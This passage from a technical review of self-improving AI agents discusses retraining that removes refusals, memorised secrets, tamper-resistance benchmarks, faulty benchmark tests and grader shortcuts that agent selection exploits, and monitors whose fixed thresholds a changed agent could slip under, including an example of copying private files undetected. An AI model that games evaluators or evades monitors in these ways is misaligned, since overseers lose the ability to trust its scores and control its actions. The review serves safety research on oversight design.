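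This result shows that an agent's own training can remove a learned restriction. It is weak evidence that an agent would remove a restriction its operators wanted to keep, because the request described the refusals as a fault, and an agent that believed this would have had good reason to remove them. The planted refusal was also narrow and recent, so it may have been easier to remove than refusals from a developer's full safety training.

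In a second staged test, Irregular planted six invented values in the training data, including a fake password-like key and a home address. TechRadar reports that the retrained model could reproduce three of them without access to the data. If an operator later used a permission layer to block access to the file that held such a secret, the secret would still be in the weights.

Irregular recommends controls wherever an agent has access to weights, training tools and a way to deploy a new model. The most direct control is to separate these powers. For example, an agent could train a model in a closed workspace, but only an operator could install the result. The system could also check the model's hash before each start against a value stored where the agent can't access it.

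### Weights built to resist retraining

Developers could try to build models whose restrictions survive retraining, instead of preventing agents from retraining them. If this worked, an agent could keep learning without losing its refusals. Research on this mostly concerns open-weight models, which anyone can download and change.

Current defences do not withstand much hostile retraining. *TamperBench* (2026), which introduces a common test for these defences, cites a finding that papers proposing them often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of retraining steps. When other researchers tested the defences, the best lasted only several hundred steps.

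Such a gap may arise partly because results depend on training settings, such as how far each step changes the weights. A defence can look strong because its designers happened to test it with settings that made the tampering less effective. *TamperBench* therefore tries a range of settings for each combination of model and tampering method. It covers 21 open-weight models and nine methods, including hostile and harmless retraining.

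Several hundred steps is not much for an agent that keeps training itself. Shao and colleagues' Absolute-Zero run took 200 steps, so a few runs of that length would exceed that number. The comparison is rough, because a step in one training method may change the weights far more than a step in another. A defence might also last longer against self-training than against hostile retraining, because self-training doesn't normally aim to remove a restriction. However, a defence that worked by making the weights hard to change at all would also prevent the agent from learning.

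### What the results mean for an immutable core

An immutable core meant to preserve an agent's values could consist of frozen weights, a fixed outside check, or a behavioural property that every version must keep. The memory and workflow experiments, which directly test frozen weights, show that the same weights can produce very different conduct. Confirming that the weights are unchanged therefore does not establish that the agent will still refuse what it used to. Irregular's tests are relevant to whether weights that nobody meant to change will actually stay the same.

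None of these results shows how well an outside check would work as the agent changes. Fokou tested OpenParallax by sending harmful actions straight to the checking system, as if the model had already stopped refusing. A check that works under those conditions should not become weaker when the model refuses less often, although it will have more harmful actions to stop. It would help much less with requests for harmful code, where the model's own refusal may be the only barrier.

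The self-training and tamper-resistance results, and the drops in refusals after changes to memory or workflow, all concern a property the agent is meant to keep. Researchers mostly measured this property after it had weakened or tried to repair it. They did not test a gate that rejects any update that leaves the agent refusing fewer harmful requests. Such a gate would also have to check that the agent still performs harmless tasks.

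A gate could easily have caught the change in SE-Agent. Out of 50 harmful requests, the original agent would have failed to refuse fewer than one on average, and the changed agent about 23. Smaller changes are much harder to detect. In Zhao and colleagues' tests with a frozen memory, the share of harmful web requests that Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed rose from 17% to 23%. A gate would need about 700 requests for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise of that size at the usual 5% significance level, if the two sets of results were independent.

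The timing of the tests also matters, because operators can test a new workflow or a retrained model before it goes into use, but an agent may add to its memory after every task. The customer-service agent's behaviour changed within ten rounds, and tests run only when the code or weights changed would have missed this. The operators would have to hold back new memories until the agent had passed a test with them, which would delay its use of what it had learned.

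## What a fixed component costs when it is wrong or out of date

A component that the agent cannot change keeps its faults until an operator finds them. A fault in an evaluator affects the scores in every round, and selection favours versions of the agent that happen to benefit from the fault. A component can also work well at first and become unsuitable as the agent around it changes.

### The faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified

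Many studies of self-improving agents, including the Darwin Gödel Machine, used SWE-bench Verified to score coding agents. To remove faulty problems from the original SWE-bench, OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 problems in 2024, and kept 500. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported a later audit, which found that many faulty tests had survived.

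The audit covered 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked the faults they reported. The audit found serious faults in 82 of the problems (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required a particular implementation and rejected other correct ones. In 26, the tests checked for features that the problem description did not mention. The remaining seven had other faults.

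For example, one test imports a function called get_annotation, a name that does not appear in the problem description. An agent that fixes the bug but gives its function another name fails the test.

The 59.4% applies only to problems that o3 often failed, where such faults are likely to be more common. The 82 faulty problems make up 16.4% of the full set, but the true share may be higher because the audit did not cover the other 362 problems. The audit was also poorly suited to finding tests that accept wrong solutions, because it started from problems that a model had failed. A self-improving agent could exploit those tests more easily.

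Tests that reject correct answers can still affect which version of an agent is selected. Suppose a benchmark has 60 tasks, and the tests for 10 of them accept only the function names that the original programmers used. A version that is good at guessing those names has an advantage on those 10 tasks over a version that chooses its own.

| | Version X | Version Y |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tasks solved, out of 50 | 25 | 23 |
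| Faulty tasks solved correctly, out of 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Correct solutions to faulty tasks that the tests accept | 0 | 4 |
| True score | 52% | 45% |
| Measured score | 42% | 45% |

X fixes more bugs, but Y has the higher score and is more likely to become a parent. Later versions then inherit Y's ability to guess names.

Memory can help a model guess what a task's tests require. OpenAI found that every frontier model it tested could reproduce the original fix or details of the problem text for some tasks. In its reasoning on one task, GPT-5.2 recalled from the project's release notes a parameter that the tests required but the problem description did not. A harness edit that encouraged such recall could raise an agent's score without making it better at fixing new bugs.

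The 82 problems are too few to explain all of the Darwin Gödel Machine's rise from 20% to 50%, unless its tasks included unusually many of them. They matter more for high scores. If they could be solved only by guessing or remembering the answer, the highest possible score without doing either would be about 84%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%.

### Why selection finds the faults

Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *The Resolution Hypothesis*, measured how much reported improvement came from faults in evaluation. They examined the largest reported gains on twelve benchmarks from methods that improve the prompts, skills, memory or harness around a frozen model. For each gain, they added to the original agent only the one-sentence instruction that seemed most responsible. Across 27 combinations of model and benchmark, this sentence recovered a median of 90% of the gain. It typically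 exploited a fault in the evaluation, such as a grader that gave credit for only one answer format.

Zeng and colleagues then repaired the evaluations that had such shortcuts and rescored the same prompts and skills. The median gain fell from 17.6 percentage points to 0.8. Rerunning the improvement methods with the repaired evaluations did not restore the gains.

Noise helps explain why shortcuts dominate. On Terminal-Bench, common selection methods picked the better of two candidates between 45% and 50% of the time, no better than chance. Small real improvements are therefore easy to miss, while a shortcut that works on nearly every task raises the score enough to be kept much more reliably. But because Zeng and colleagues looked for shortcuts behind the largest gains, their results do not show that smaller gains are false.

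### A monitor tuned to an earlier version

A monitor usually depends on an assumption about what behaviour is normal. Suppose a monitor flags any run in which a coding agent writes to more than 35 files. The original agent writes to an average of 20 files per run, with a standard deviation of 5, so the monitor flags about 0.1% of ordinary runs.

A later version plans its edits better and needs to write to only 8 files. It could also copy 20 private files into another folder during the same run without triggering a warning, because the total would be only 28. Another version splits its code into many small files and writes to an average of 40 per run. If the spread stays the same, the monitor flags 84% of its ordinary runs, and the people who receive the warnings will probably start to ignore them.

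Carlucci and colleagues, who describe this gap for newly installed models, propose requiring the system to detect when an agent's abilities exceed what its safeguards were set up for, then either upgrade the safeguards or restrict the agent to what they can cover. In a self-improving agent, any accepted edit could create this mismatch. Operators could keep each new version on restricted permissions until they have measured its ordinary behaviour and adjusted the monitor.

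### Ways to change a fixed part

The simplest way to keep an evaluator up to date would be to let the agent revise it, but the revisions need a separate check, like the one that *Hyperagents* applies to changes in the improvement procedure. *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* (2026) tested agents that edited both their code and the tests for it. These agents could improve their results on their own tests without improving on a hidden evaluation.

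**Operator replacement between runs** is the most direct method. Ganesan repaired the Infinity Machine's faulty verifiers this way. It depends on people noticing the fault, and the replacement may be faulty too. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a successor to SWE-bench Verified, but later estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the new benchmark's tasks were broken. OpenAI then withdrew its endorsement, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

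Somebody also has to be responsible for updates. Carlucci and colleagues found that developers publicly document sandboxes, access controls and lists of permitted commands, but not who maintains the rules behind them. Companies may assign this job internally without disclosing it.

**Human approval of proposed changes** lets software search for those changes. *OpenComputer* (2026) compared its automatic checkers with a reference evaluation on 450 simple computer tasks and found disagreements on 159. The checkers were at fault in 76, and an automatic procedure repaired 68. The checkers' agreement with human labels on 120 separate tasks rose from 85.2% to 94.1%.

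More than half of the disagreements were not the checker's fault, so changing the checker after every disagreement would have been a mistake. A reviewer could approve each repair after seeing which stored versions would gain or lose from it. This would give the reviewer evidence besides the agent's own explanation.

**A slower outer loop** improves the evaluator separately and checks it on data kept out of that process. In *Who Grades the Grader?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built an evaluator from small programs that each detect one kind of flaw. They searched for a combination of these detectors that agreed with ten reference examples, and audited it on separate examples that the search had no access to. Agents that used this evaluator to improve their skills gained 88–110% as much as they did with correct answers or the best available scoring guide.

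When the researchers removed the safeguards based on the reference examples, the evaluator stopped detecting anything useful. Even with the safeguards, agents learned to exploit the evaluator for written reports. An independent judge caught this, and adding one detector fixed it. The set of ten examples is also small. If the examples are independent, an evaluator that is right only 74% of the time has about a 5% chance of getting all ten right.

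### Evaluators that evolve under a frozen referee

Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, put the search for better evaluators inside the agent's own improvement process. Each version in the archive contains agents that do tasks, such as writing papers, and evaluators that judge the work. It also contains an agent that edits all of them. The system works as follows:

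1. It freezes one evaluator for a period called an epoch.
2. During the epoch, this evaluator scores the task agents' work, and the search produces new task agents and new evaluators.
3. The system tests the new evaluators on an anchor, a fixed set of examples with known answers. For paper reviewers, the anchor consists of human decisions to accept or reject papers.
4. At the end of the epoch, a challenger replaces the current evaluator only if a cautious estimate of its accuracy on the anchor is higher.
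5. After a replacement, the system erases every score that depended on the old evaluator. It scores old versions again only when the search returns to them.

The cautious estimate is the 5th percentile of a probability distribution for the evaluator's accuracy. If the current evaluator judged 80 of 100 examples correctly, its estimate is about 0.73. Ten examples are weak evidence, so a challenger that judged 9 of 10 correctly gets about 0.64 and does not replace the current evaluator.

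The anchor, the test-running program, and the rule for replacing evaluators stay fixed throughout. The table compares the best agents with those from a similar search whose evaluators never changed.

| Task | Fixed evaluators | Evolving evaluators | Who or what judged the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE, long programming tasks | 75.0% | 82.1% | The benchmark's tests |
| Polyglot, shorter programming tasks | 69.9% | 71.7% | The benchmark's tests |
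| Papers accepted | 21.8% | 40.5% | Four automated reviewers |
| Proofs, average score out of 7 | 3.73 | 4.33 | Three automated graders |

The programming results are weak evidence because the differences are small. The scores were 23 and 21 out of 28 held-out tasks on DeepSWE, and 119 and 116 tasks on Polyglot.

It is also doubtful that the evolving code reviewer caused the gain on DeepSWE. Iacob and colleagues report that every reviewer except the last accepted at least 80% of the patches that failed the tests, and so gave the search almost no useful signal. The search had found its best coder before the last reviewer took over. The gain may have come from edits to code that the coder and reviewer shared, or from chance.

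The paper-writing result is stronger because all four reviewers, including the three that this system had not produced, accepted more papers from the new writer. However, no human experts judged the papers. The proof-writing result depends more on the choice of judges. Without the system's own grader, its prover scored 4.03, slightly below the 4.08 of a hand-designed prover.

In another experiment, a fixed reviewer eventually accepted all 75 of the writer's validation papers, although people had accepted only half of the papers in the anchor. Its score was then useless for telling a good writer from a better one.

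Iacob and colleagues also corrected a bias by replacing the reviewer. The reviewer from the fixed search accepted AI-written papers 1.42 to 1.91 times as often as human-written ones. The evolving system took AI-written papers that an old reviewer had accepted, added them to the test cases, and gave new reviewers credit for rejecting them. The resulting reviewer accepted about 30% of each kind, but its accuracy on human-written papers was 80%, compared with 88% for the biased reviewer.

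### Where the regress ends

If an evaluator needs another evaluator to check it, the second seems to need a third, and so on. Each method above ends this regress by keeping something unchanged that is further removed from the agent's routine tasks.

| Method | What can change | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Operator replacement | The evaluator, between runs | The operators' authority to decide |
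| Human approval | The evaluator, after a proposal | The approval step and the reviewer's role |
| Slower outer loop | The evaluator, through its own search | The reference examples and the audit set |
| Frozen referee | The evaluator, between epochs | The anchor and the rule for replacement |

More faults can be corrected when the reviewer is replaceable and the test used to judge it is fixed instead. In the Red Queen Gödel Machine, a reviewer that has become too lenient can be replaced during a run, whereas a locked reviewer would stay in place. The fixed part's task is also easier. Nobody knows in advance whether a new paper deserves acceptance, but people have already accepted or rejected thousands of old ones, and those decisions can be used to test a reviewer. The agent that writes the papers cannot change those decisions, however persuasive its papers become.

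The new fixed anchor can still be wrong. Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that a weak or biased anchor lets evaluators drift, and that even a good one limits them to what it can measure. In a blog post about the project, they suggest adding other goals and keeping the anchor as a guardrail, as they did with the AI-written papers. Human reviewers can also miss errors, since three engineers had reviewed each of the 82 faulty problems in SWE-bench Verified.

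Every method needs a fixed point, but mistakes in a well-chosen one are easier to find and repair. Like a reference monitor, the fixed point should be small and protected from changes by the agent. Operators also need to check it against new cases from time to time, because a fixed point built from old papers may be a poor guide to new kinds of research.

### When old scores stop being comparable

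Scores from before and after a change to the evaluator may measure different things. Suppose operators repair the ten faulty tests in the earlier example, and a new version, Z, scores 48% on the repaired tests. The archive still lists X at 42% and Y at 45%, so Z appears to be the best. But X would score 52% if the operators tested it again.

Agents need to be re-scored before a decision that would otherwise compare scores from different evaluators, such as which version to build on, which to put into use, or whether agents have improved over the past year. Scores that did not depend on the changed evaluator remain valid, and versions that no decision involves can be re-scored later.

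When Iacob and colleagues replaced an evaluator but kept the old scores, the new evaluator had little effect because the ranking of versions hardly changed and the search kept returning to the same ones.

Re-scoring can take a lot of computation if evaluators change often. The Red Queen Gödel Machine can replace evaluators only after 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on evaluations, which limits the total number of repeated scores to twice the number of evaluations. A run of 12,288 evaluations therefore needs at most 24,576 repeated scores, compared with about 75 million if everything were re-scored after each evaluation.

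How much work operators must redo also depends on what has changed. If only the tests have changed, operators can run the new ones on saved solutions, but if the tasks, tools or time limits have changed, the old agents have to attempt the tasks again. For instance, Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page reports results on 484 of the 500 problems and notes a major upgrade in February 2026 to the harness that runs the models. An agent that solved 400 problems and failed all 16 of the omitted ones would score 80.0% on the full set and 82.6% on the smaller one. Operators can use saved results to correct for the omitted problems, but they need new runs to measure the effect of the new harness.
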